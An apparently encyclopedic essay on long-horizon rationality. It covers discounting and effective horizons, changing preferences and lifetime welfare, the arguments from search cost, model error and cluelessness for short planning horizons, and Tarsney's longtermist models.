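# Long-horizon rationality and the problem of saying what a person or humanity wants over time

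## What rational action over a long period requires

Long-horizon rationality is the study of choices whose results arrive over decades or centuries. Its central question is what an agent would have to know, work out and want to make such a choice well. Economists class these as intertemporal choices, which Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) define in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* as decisions that trade off costs and benefits at different times. Philosophers and decision theorists also study these choices. They disagree about how far ahead it is worth planning, whether a person's wants at different ages form a coherent whole, and whether "how well her life went" has a definite meaning. Similar disputes arise about humanity over many generations.

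Suppose a woman of 25 has to choose between a career in medicine and one as a musician, and will judge her choice again at 45 and 65. To choose rationally, she needs a usable forecast of where each career leads, a plan she can compute, and a standard of success that stays the same long enough for her to measure the plan against it.

Her forecast has to cover her own future behavior as well as the future of hospitals and concert halls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. He can review it only if he accepts the commission, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review, so it is doubtful that he ought to accept. It is similarly doubtful that someone who would drop out of medical school in the third year ought to enroll.

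Computing the best plan is hard even with good forecasts. Forty yearly decisions with two options each make about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible careers, even without counting chance events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the ideal agent of economic theory as having complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve the resulting optimization problem. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", wanted to replace this agent with one whose rationality fits the information and computing power that real organisms have.

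The standard can be hard to apply even at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Jay, who is choosing among a stimulating job with low pay, a dull job with very good pay, and one in between. He prefers the stimulating job to the middle one and the middle one to the dull one, because in each case the difference in pay seems too small to matter. But he prefers the dull job to the stimulating one, because that difference in pay is large. His preferences are circular, so whichever job he considers, there is another he prefers. Even if the 25-year-old avoids Jay's problem, she may rank the careers differently by 45.

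### Ends, preferences and welfare

Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's ends, given one's beliefs. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps toward quitting. Instrumental rationality does not require someone with a long plan to intend every step from the start. A student who has just begun a doctorate need not yet intend to file the final paperwork, since she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes.

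On desire-based theories, what an agent has reason to do depends on what she wants, while on value-based theories it depends on what is worth wanting, whether or not she wants it. The difference matters over forty years because a standard based on value could stay the same while her desires change.

A desire concerns one thing, such as playing music in public, while a preference compares two, such as a career in music and one in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) defends the stronger view that preferences in economics are and ought to be total, meaning they include everything the agent thinks relevant to the comparison. A person can desire both careers but cannot, without contradiction, strictly prefer each to the other.

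Utility is a number that represents preference. Economists used the word for an amount of pleasure until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure such amounts. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive magnitudes from preferences over gambles. Suppose the woman ranks success in music first, medicine second and failure in music last. We can assign success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between medicine for certain and a 40% chance of success in music (with failure otherwise), then medicine has a utility of 0.4.

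The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though, and the values describe her preferences at one time. If the same exercise at 45 gives medicine a value of 0.7, the method doesn't put that figure on the same scale as the earlier one, so adding or averaging the two requires a further assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains welfare, or well-being, as what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else. Welfare differs from the satisfaction of preferences because people care about more than themselves. The woman might become a doctor in a poor district out of a sense of justice, get what she preferred, and be worse off for it.

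Bramble's *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* sets out the usual distinction between three kinds of welfare, based on the length of time they cover. Momentary welfare is how well someone is faring at a particular moment. Periodic welfare is how well she fares over a period longer than a moment but shorter than her life, such as her years at medical school. Lifetime welfare is how well her life as a whole goes for her.

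### Discounting and the two horizons

The standard way to put benefits at different times into one figure is exponential discounting, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. Let u₀ be the utility she gets in the present period, u₁ the utility in the next, and so on. Let γ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1. The value of the whole stream is the sum of γᵗ·uₜ over all periods:

U = u₀ + γ·u₁ + γ²·u₂ + γ³·u₃ + …

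Economists often express the discount factor γ as a discount rate r, where γ = 1/(1 + r). A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1% per period, and a γ of 0.9 to about 11%.

The discount factor γ can be converted into a length of time. A benefit of 1 in every period forever has the value S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and multiplying by γ gives γS = S − 1, so S = 1/(1 − γ). The endless stream is therefore worth as much as 1/(1 − γ) periods without discounting, a number called the effective horizon. It is 10 periods when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a machine learning paper, also uses the figure of 100.

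Benefits beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight falls after the tenth period. But a small change in γ can greatly change how much her later verdicts count. If the periods are years and γ = 0.9, a benefit at 45 has 12% of the weight of the same benefit at 25, and a benefit at 65 has about 1.5%. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 82% and 67%.

A decision can involve two horizons. The evaluation horizon is the period over which results count, and the planning horizon is how far ahead the agent looks when choosing. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) draw this distinction for software agents in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, and give each horizon its own discount factor. The evaluation horizon is fixed by the problem, while the planning horizon is a setting of the planner. Similarly, a person may care about her whole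 life but plan only the next five years. She would generally do worse this way if her model of the world were accurate, but when the model has errors, the shorter planning horizon can give better results.

Exponential discounting also makes an agent's plans time-consistent, meaning that she still prefers a plan when its later steps fall due, provided she has learned nothing new. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. When the fiftieth day comes, they prefer one apple now to two the next day, so they abandon the plan. An exponential discounter cannot reverse her preference in this way. Today she compares γ⁵⁰ times the value of one apple with γ⁵¹ times the value of two, and dividing both by γ⁵⁰ gives the comparison she will make on the fiftieth day.

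Still, a person may never depart from her original plan and yet come to regret it. *Dynamic Consistency and Regret* (2016) models a saver who does this. In the paper's preferred version, she wishes at 65 that she had saved about three times as much. She discounts the past in the same way as the future, so at 65 she gives little weight to the spending she enjoyed at 30 and full weight to the savings she now lacks. Her preferences follow the same formula throughout, but at 65 she applies it from a later date.

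### Plans, preferences and lifetime welfare

Three doubts about long-run rationality tend to be raised together and are easily confused. The first is that long plans fail to achieve the aims for which people adopted them. The second is that preferences held at different times, or by different people, do not combine into a single ranking. The third is that lifetime welfare has no definition. Any of these could be true while the other two are false, as the career choice can show.

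Suppose that nobody can foresee the market for doctors or musicians more than five years ahead, so every forty-year plan goes wrong. Suppose also that the woman wants the same thing at every age, a life with as much pleasure as possible, and that everyone else wants this for her too. Finally, suppose that lifetime welfare is the sum of pleasure over a life. These preferences are easy to combine because they agree, and lifetime welfare has an exact definition. She can look back and say how well her life went, even though she could never have planned it.

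A person's preferences at different times may not combine, even if the world is predictable and her plans work as intended. A woman might want music above everything at 25, plan for it and succeed. At 45 she might want the security and family life that pursuing music kept her from having, and no rule settles how much each set of preferences should count. The same could happen between two people, such as a mother and daughter who disagree about what to do with a farm. If welfare is a matter of pleasure, each life still has a definite level of welfare, because adding up pleasures does not require anyone to reconcile preferences.

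In a third case, the woman and everyone around her agree throughout her life that building a hospital in her home town matters more than anything else she could do. She trains as a doctor, follows a thirty-year plan and gets the hospital built. There are no conflicting preferences to resolve, but the question of whether her life was good *for her* could still have no answer, because a shared ranking of projects doesn't measure how well she fared.

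The claims become linked once someone adds a premise. If lifetime welfare consists in the satisfaction of all the preferences a person has over her life, then it has no total when those preferences can't be combined. If a plan succeeds only when the person approves of it later in life, then a plan that went exactly as intended can still fail because her preferences changed. Both premises have some appeal, but anyone who relies on one has to defend it.

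### The positions

The ideal agent of economic theory plans his whole future at once. The blog essay *Rationality over the long term* describes two more realistic pictures. In one, a person holds nested plans, with global aims at the top and local steps beneath. In the other, life resembles the philosopher Otto Neurath's raft, built from whatever materials are at hand, and the person deliberates only locally. The essay favours local decisions guided by medium-term strategy and distant goals, and warns that someone may be rational at every step and still end up far from the goals she chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice is about this kind of problem, in which each choice in a series seems well suited to a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly.

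Some philosophers and economists doubt that preferences change much over time, which would leave little to combine. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that many apparent changes of taste, including addiction and fashion, come from changes in prices and information while the underlying preferences stay the same. Others accept that preferences change. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls held that all parts of a life deserve equal concern, whereas Derek Parfit allowed a person to treat her distant self somewhat as she would treat another person.

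A different proposal replaces a person's actual preferences with "ideally considered" ones, which she would have after thorough, calm deliberation with all the relevant information. These might agree where her actual preferences conflict, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences notes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what they are. Comparisons between people raise a further problem, because many have doubted that one person's happiness can be compared with another's on a single scale. Recent work on measuring happiness and life satisfaction has challenged that doubt.

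The simplest position on lifetime welfare is additivism, defended by Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, which holds that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare at each moment in it. Michael Slote gives the prime of life more weight than childhood or old age. David Velleman holds that the story of a life determines its value, so a life that begins in misery and improves may be better than one that declines into misery, even if the moments in each add up to the same total. Bramble goes further and denies that there is such a thing as welfare at a moment or over part of a life, which leaves only lifetime welfare.

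None of these philosophers thinks that lifetime welfare is a confused idea. G. E. Moore and T. M. Scanlon raised more radical doubts. Moore argued that "good for me" makes no sense as something distinct from "good". Scanlon thought that success in one's rational aims and good personal relations, among other things, make a life go well, but he thought it unlikely that any theory would ever explain what unifies such things or how to weigh them against one another.

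## The case for short planning horizons

A long plan can fail even if the person who made it never changes her mind. Four main arguments favor planning over shorter periods: long plans take too much computation, they depend on models that contain errors, nobody can tell what an act will do in the distant future, and governments learn more from small reforms than from grand designs.

Most of these arguments support only a short planning horizon as a way of reaching distant goals, although parts of the political argument also support a short evaluation horizon.

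### Search cost and replanning

Suppose a player has six choices at every move of a game. She has to compare 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, lines of play to look 8 moves ahead, and 6²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, to look 25 moves ahead. A computer that checks a billion lines a second would need about two thousandths of a second for the first search and about 900 years for the second. Good programs skip many lines that could not change the result, but the work still grows exponentially. Without such shortcuts, a computer six times as fast can look only one move further in the same time.

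In his blog post *Against long term thinking*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving describes a kalah program he wrote in high school that played well without looking to the end of the game. In kalah, two players move stones around a small board and capture them. A game usually lasts 20 to 30 moves and ends when one player has no stones left on her side. She then gets all the stones on her opponent's side, which can add a lot to her score.

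The program tried every line of play to a fixed depth and counted only the points scored within that depth. At first it looked 4 or 5 moves ahead, and a human could beat it by conceding a few points early and planning for the windfall. Irving then made it fast enough to look 7 or 8 moves ahead. After that it won every game by a wide margin and took the windfall too, although its search didn't reach the end of the game until late in play.

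In Irving's explanation, control of the board decides the game, and points scored late in an 8-move search usually go to the player who has control. A player with many safe options at move 5 is more likely to score at moves 6 to 8. So a program that maximizes points over 8 moves also tends to gain control, without being programmed to.

The program also replanned after each of its opponent's replies. It played only the first move of each 8-move plan, then searched 8 moves ahead from the new position, so its second search reached 10 moves into the game. By the time it could search to the end of the game, it already controlled the board.

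The program's short lookahead served a long-run goal, since Irving judged the program by who won. Looking 8 moves ahead worked because the points at that stage were a good sign of who would win. The same method failed at 5 moves. Irving doesn't report how many games were played, and the example doesn't show whether a five-year plan for a 25-year-old is more like looking 5 moves ahead or 8. If she takes the best-paid job on offer every year, she may earn more early on but never qualify as a doctor.

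One remedy is to add an estimate of long-run value at the point where the search stops. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a planner that sums the rewards over the next few steps and adds a learned estimate of everything that comes later. In one simulated environment, looking 5 steps ahead worked much better than looking 1 step ahead, but looking 9 steps ahead was no better than 5. Similarly, a medical student can plan one term at a time if she has a fair idea of what a degree will be worth.

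In some problems, looking further ahead stops helping after a certain point, even when forecasts are free and perfect. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) calls this point the effective planning horizon and defines it as the length of lookahead beyond which more information about the future does not increase a battery operator's profit.

A planner can also shorten the search by deciding less often. If the 25-year-old decides once a decade instead of every year, she has only 16 possible careers to compare over forty years, not 1.1 trillion. The amount of search required is therefore an argument against planning far ahead in detail, but a rough plan for forty years may take little effort.

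Irving recommends looking 10 to 50 or 100 years ahead in human affairs. The Long Now Foundation encourages people to think about the next 10,000 years, which he considers 100 to 200 times too long. If civilization survives, he expects strong AI to arrive in the next 10 to 100 years, and he thinks it will almost entirely determine who has control afterwards. Climate change matters in the longer run, but it also matters within the century, so someone planning 100 years ahead already has reason to deal with it. In his view, a longer horizon would be useful only if something affected the distant future alone, or affected it differently from the near future.

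The recommendation depends on two assumptions that kalah cannot support. The first is that the decisive period falls within a century. Kalah players know roughly how long a game lasts, but nobody knows how long history will last. The second is that few choices have effects that appear only after that century. A 100-year planner would miss, for example, a waste store that stays sealed for 300 years and then leaks. Still, Irving sets the limit because he thinks winning control in the next century is the best way to influence later ones, so he too is defending a method and keeping the long-run goal.

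### Errors in the model

An agent that has learned its model of the world from limited data may do better by planning less far ahead, even if it has unlimited computing power. Jiang and colleagues proved results about this for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states. Each action brings a reward and leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

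In the simplest version, the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities from n observations of each action in each state. It then adopts the policy that would be best if its estimates were right, using a planning discount factor γ that may be lower than the evaluation discount factor γ_eval. This policy and the best possible one are both scored in the real world with γ_eval. The planning loss is the gap between their scores in the starting state where that gap is largest.

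Their Theorem 1 shows that, for fixed rewards, more policies can be optimal under some set of transition probabilities as γ rises, and those that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be. When γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state can be optimal. To prove the theorem, they take a world in which a policy is optimal for an impatient planner and slow it down by adding a chance that nothing happens at each step. With the right chance, a more patient planner ranks all policies in the slower world exactly as the impatient one ranked them in the original.

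By the same theorem, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal for γ close enough to 1, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. This assumes that the highest available reward differs between some states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies that can be optimal, the greater the risk that one looks best only because of chance errors in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it also happens when someone fits a very flexible curve to a few points.

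Theorem 2 puts an upper limit on the planning loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max·(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²]·√[ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward in one period and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from impatience, which equals the largest possible total of the underweighted future rewards. It falls to zero when γ = γ_eval.

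The second term is the loss from errors in the model. The square root is the error in one-step predictions, which shrinks as n grows and increases slightly with the number of policies. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is the square of the effective horizon. The horizon appears once because the values the agent estimates get larger as it counts more periods, and again because errors accumulate from one period to the next. The 2 is there because the agent may both overrate the policy it chose and underrate the best one.

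To illustrate the trade-off, let R_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ_eval = 0.99, with 10 states, 2 actions and at most 1,024 policies. If h is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the limit is 100 − h + c·h², where c is about 0.052 for n = 10,000 and 0.0052 for n = 1,000,000.

| Planning discount factor γ | Effective horizon h | Limit on loss, n = 10,000 | Limit on loss, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
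| 0.5 | 2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100.9 | 82.1 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 180.5 | 63.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 521.8 | 52.2 |

With 10,000 observations of each action in each state, the limit is lowest near γ = 0.9, or a horizon of about 10 periods. With a million, it is lowest at about 96 periods, nearly the full horizon of 100.

The bound is very loose, though. A policy that earns the maximum reward of 1 in every period has a value of 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. A limit of 95.2 therefore rules out almost nothing, and a limit of 521.8 rules out nothing. The number of policies also matters less than Theorem 1 might suggest. Replacing 1,024 policies with a single one would reduce the second term by only about 30%, so most of the penalty for long horizons comes from the squared horizon. The formula shows why less data favours a shorter horizon, but it would be a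 bad way to choose the horizon.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and fixed γ_eval at 0.99. For each problem, they simulated an agent that had seen 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, using 1,000 datasets of each size. They tried planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99.

The best planning discount factor, γ, averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the amount of data. These values give an effective horizon of only two or three periods, although the agent was scored over about 100 periods. The best γ increased with more data in almost all of the problems. Choosing γ from the bound would give γ = 0 for data sets this small.

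They also tested a planner that had an accurate simulator but could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each choice. Although episodes lasted hundreds of steps, an intermediate search depth of fewer than 20 steps always scored highest, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. So limited computation can have the same effect as limited data, because a few thousand samples give only a rough estimate of what happens many steps ahead.

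These results may not carry over to careers. In the random problems, each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice would fade within a few steps. Entering medical school, by contrast, affects what someone can do for decades. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticize the earlier bounds for ignoring this kind of structure. Their own bound accounts for how much actions affect which state comes next and how much the states differ in value. If actions have no effect on later states, looking ahead gains nothing.

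Lefebvre and Durand also study agents that can't observe everything relevant. They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and made some states look alike to the agent. The fewer states the agent could tell apart, the shorter the horizon beyond which planning further ahead didn't change the best policy. When all the states looked the same, an agent that considered only the next reward did as well as any other.

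In a second experiment, agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the most patient agents did best. With a little sensor noise, less patient agents could do better, and with a lot of noise, none learned the task. The agents in the random problems acted only on their latest observation, but people have memories and can ask questions, which should make a longer horizon more useful to them.

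### Tests with learned world models

Recent tests use world models, programs that have learned to predict how their surroundings will change after each action. To look 20 steps ahead, a planner usually feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how small errors then compound, and recommends methods that return regularly to real observations. Replanning is one way to do this, because each new plan starts from what has happened so far.

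*HaM-World* (2026) varied how far one planner looked ahead on four simulated control tasks, without changing the model. The default of 6 steps was best on two tasks, while 12 and 14 steps were best on the others. At 20 steps, the planner scored 5% above its default score on one task and 9%, 16% and 86% below it on the other three. It also took more than three times as long to make each decision.

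Some of this decline may come from a less thorough search at longer horizons. The planner evaluated the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, although there are many more possible 20-step plans than 6-step ones. It also added an estimate of long-run value at the end of each plan, so even the 6-step planner took account of later rewards.

A model that predicts well one step ahead may still be useless for distant goals. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differ by a factor of seven. When the goal was far away, planning with either of the two most accurate versions did worse than acting at random, although allowing more steps softened this result.

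In other tests, planners did not look far enough ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner had to rank an expert's actions against 100 random sequences on tasks such as closing a drawer, with the goal 20 steps away. When it looked 5 steps ahead, it ranked the expert's actions on average at about the 35th percentile, where 0 is best and 50 is chance. At 10 steps, they ranked at about the 16th percentile, and at 20 steps the planner always ranked them first.

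On the drawer task, the planner that looked 5 steps ahead ranked the expert below most of the random sequences. Similarly, a medical student with debts and no income after one year seems to have chosen worse than a friend who took the first job he could find.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a model that could predict much further ahead than its planner looked. At 75 steps, the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move, but the planner looked just 25 steps ahead, toward goals 100 steps away.

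Errors also depend on how many predictions the planner chains together, and it needs fewer when each one covers more time. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a detailed model with a coarser one that takes longer steps. The detailed model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarser one was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) tests a model that can make predictions over different lengths of time. On a task with two rooms and a goal 100 steps away, success rose from 36% to 68%, though this figure uses the best of three planners. Similarly, a person can be fairly confident that a doctor will earn a good living in twenty years without predicting each year in between.

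A short horizon can also prevent an agent from improving its model. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values reducing its uncertainty with one that plans only for reward. On two tasks that called for several observations before acting, the first agent had no advantage at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, because the benefits of further observations came too late to affect its choices. At γ = 0.99, its success rate was higher than the reward-only agent's by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. A 25-year-old who looks only two years ahead may likewise see no point in spending six months finding out what hospital work is like, which would leave her with the poor model that made a short horizon sensible.

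The argument from model error assumes a long-run goal. Jiang and colleagues scored every policy at γ_eval = 0.99, so when a planner with γ = 0.5 did better, its advantage was measured over about 100 periods. The argument also implies that people with long-run goals should look further ahead as their models improve, which someone who cared only about the next two years would have no reason to do.

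### Cluelessness

Nobody has data on how ordinary acts turn out after a thousand years, so more data can't correct a model's errors about them. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are clueless about nearly all the consequences of what they do, and used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) applies the problem to getting out of bed. Someone who gets up early may write more, and her writing may influence students who will later hold political power. It is hard to say whether this would make the distant future better or worse.

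One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Helping an elderly woman across the street may disturb traffic and so change which children are conceived, but this is as likely to prevent the birth of a future dictator as to cause it. Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for cases of "simple cluelessness", in which a person has no more reason to expect a distant effect from one act than from another.

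Greaves contrasts these cases with "complex cluelessness", in which there is evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. Her main example is paying for anti-malarial bed nets, which may have indirect effects on population. Thorstad and Mogensen think everyday choices often involve complex cluelessness too, and Greaves mentions spending on clothes and giving up caffeine as examples.

If distant effects make up most of an act's expected value, it may be unclear how a rational person could ever choose, and she may have to think for years about a decision as small as setting an alarm clock. Gathering evidence adds to that time, and nobody knows its distant effects either.

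Assigning exact probabilities doesn't help much, because nobody can reliably tell very small ones apart. If a woman thinks getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe, she should get up, unless she thinks sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing one. To ignore tiny probabilities, she would need to know which ones are small enough to ignore.

Another approach represents her beliefs with many probability assignments at once, but she then needs a rule for choosing between acts. If an act is permissible whenever at least one assignment ranks it best, then almost anything is permissible, including harmful acts such as poisoning pigeons. Requiring every assignment to rank an act best would rule out almost everything.

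Thorstad and Mogensen instead ask how to decide, which Herbert Simon distinguished from what to do. A man who buys the best available stock because voices in his head told him to has made the right purchase irrationally. Someone can also decide rationally without knowing which act is best. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that a clueless person should often use a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the available information.

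The obvious advantage of heuristics is that they save effort. They can also be more accurate, for a reason similar to the one behind Jiang and colleagues' results. Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to predict too high or too low, and variance is how much the predictions would change with a new set of data. Adding information usually reduces bias but increases variance. Someone predicting how many miles a car will last should consider its make and model, but also including the driver's weight will probably make her predictions worse. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players will do quite well by predicting that this player will win.

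The advice depends on what is at stake. A person with a billion dollars to give away should study the long-term effects of projects that aim at the distant future. If she has five hundred dollars, she should pass the decision to a larger organization if she can, and otherwise do a quick version of the same study. When deciding whether to get out of bed, she should choose quickly and consider only the near future.

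This seems sensible, but the case for greater accuracy is weaker here than in the tennis example. Researchers could check the tennis rule against match results, but nobody can check whether ignoring distant effects improves the distant future. Thorstad and Mogensen count this lack of testing against elaborate long-term models, but it applies to their heuristics too. The argument from effort avoids this problem, because people lose nothing by skipping a year of thought that would leave them as clueless as before.

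Neither argument implies that distant effects are unimportant. Thorstad and Mogensen defend the claim that these effects make up most of the expected value of most acts, and they want to show that this claim doesn't make everyday life impossible. Christian Tarsney has tried to answer a separate question, how well distant effects can be predicted, with a quantitative model.

### Muddling through and piecemeal reform

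The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps in government in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Under the textbook method, an official setting inflation policy would list all the relevant values in order of importance, list every possible policy, and use the best theory to work out which policy serves those values best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem. Officials instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, choose one, see what happens and try again.

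He thought this was a good method as well as a common one. Past changes are the best guide to what a similar small change will do. An official who moves in small steps doesn't have to make predictions beyond her knowledge, can test her earlier predictions as she goes, and can correct a mistake fairly quickly. This is replanning, except that the official never works out the long plan whose first step she is taking.

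Lindblom also doubted that the official could state her goals in advance. People often don't know how they rank employment against stable prices until they face a choice between particular policies. They can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. In his example, American liberals and conservatives both wanted to extend old-age insurance, liberals to strengthen federal welfare programs and conservatives to reduce union demands for private pensions. On his account, policy moves toward objectives that change as people reconsider them. This goes further than the argument about how much computation search takes, since the kalah program had a fixed aim and only its method was short-sighted. But his argument supports revisable goals, which may still concern the distant future.

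Karl Popper made a related argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "utopian" reformers, who want to rebuild society according to a blueprint, with "piecemeal" reformers, who change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts. If a piecemeal reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can see what caused it. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change had which effect. Such a government also tends to suppress complaints, because any great reconstruction causes many of them, and so it loses evidence of its mistakes.

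Popper added that people may stop wanting what a blueprint describes before it can be carried out. A society that seemed ideal to the people who planned it may not seem ideal to their successors, who would then have made sacrifices for something they don't want. These arguments are compatible with long-run goals. Popper allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have an ideal society in mind and hope that humanity will reach it one day.

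But he also argued on moral grounds that reformers should fight the greatest and most urgent evils of the present rather than pursue the greatest ultimate good, because every generation, including the living one, has a claim not to be made unhappy where this can be avoided. This argument does favour nearer goals. It would limit what a government could do to people now for the sake of people in 200 years, even with perfect forecasts. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone's welfare at all times would reject it, and the evidence about search and model error could not settle that disagreement.

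Making policy in small steps has drawbacks. Lindblom admitted that his method could miss excellent policies because no series of small changes leads to them. Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that it works only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the available means of dealing with them change slowly. The method also relies on mistakes being correctable. A government can repeal a tax after two years, but it can't bring back an extinct species. Other projects, such as dams, are of no use until they are finished. Choices like these require looking further ahead before starting.

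## The case for planning far ahead

Some choices have effects that last for centuries, and a planner who looks only ten years ahead ignores most of those effects. Longtermists hold that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future, because that future could be so long. Even if humanity never leaves Earth, it could survive for another 500 million years, until a brighter sun makes the planet too hot for complex life.

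The natural objection is that nobody can predict effects so far away. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no one who considered effects rationally would rely on a forecast of more than a few centuries. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) quantifies this objection. He grants longtermists' ethics and decision theory, under which people should assign exact probabilities, value a future by the total welfare in it, and choose the act with the highest expected value. He mostly chooses factual assumptions that count against longtermists, to test whether their case still holds.

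### How long an effect lasts

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programs in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would very slightly raise the chance that civilization survives the next 1,000 years. He counts only the research's benefits after those 1,000 years, which continue until something cancels them.

A later catastrophe could cancel the research's benefits by destroying the civilization it had saved. A new intelligent species could also cancel them, whether it evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, because a civilization would then have existed even if humanity had died out. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years. Tarsney writes r for the expected number of such events per year and assumes that it stays constant.

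The chance that the effect still exists after t years is then e^(−rt), and its expected duration is 1/r years. If r is 1%, the effect lasts 100 years on average and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If r is 0.01%, it lasts 10,000 years on average and has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. So r works like a discount rate and 1/r like an effective horizon, although distant benefits count for less only because they are less likely to happen.

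An act makes a lasting difference only if what would have happened without it would also have lasted. If a country would have adopted a good law ten years later anyway, securing it now gains only ten years of its benefits, even if the law lasts forever. Tarsney suggests that preventing extinction may do more expected good than reforming institutions or moral values, since later generations can more easily undo a reform or achieve it themselves.

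### The steady-state and cubic-growth models

The calculation also depends on p, the amount by which $1 million of research raises the chance of survival. Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked only on raising that chance for 1,000 years, they could raise it by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over that period, of which $1 million buys about 20,000. That is a share of 2 × 10⁻¹², and 1% of it gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

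In the steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, which is 600,000 times the benefit of the health programs. Leaving aside the date when Earth becomes uninhabitable, which barely affects the threshold, the research is worth

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 × 1/r = 0.000000012 / r

times as much as the health programs. It wins only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, or one cancelling event in about 83 million years. Tarsney thinks that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may exceed this by itself.

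In the cubic-growth model, people begin to settle other stars 1,000 years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Each settled star supports 300 million people on average. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, although more slowly once the settlers leave the Milky Way. The research is then the better choice if r, the rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years.

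The table gives the expected value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programs.

| Yearly rate r | Expected duration of the effect | Steady-state model | Cubic-growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

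At 1%, the research falls short by a factor of about 800,000 in both models, because the effect will probably end before people settle many stars. From 0.01% to 0.001%, the cubic-growth figure rises 10,000 times, because the effect lasts ten times as long and covers about a thousand times as many stars. Even then, nearly all the value comes within one or two million years, so Tarsney suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

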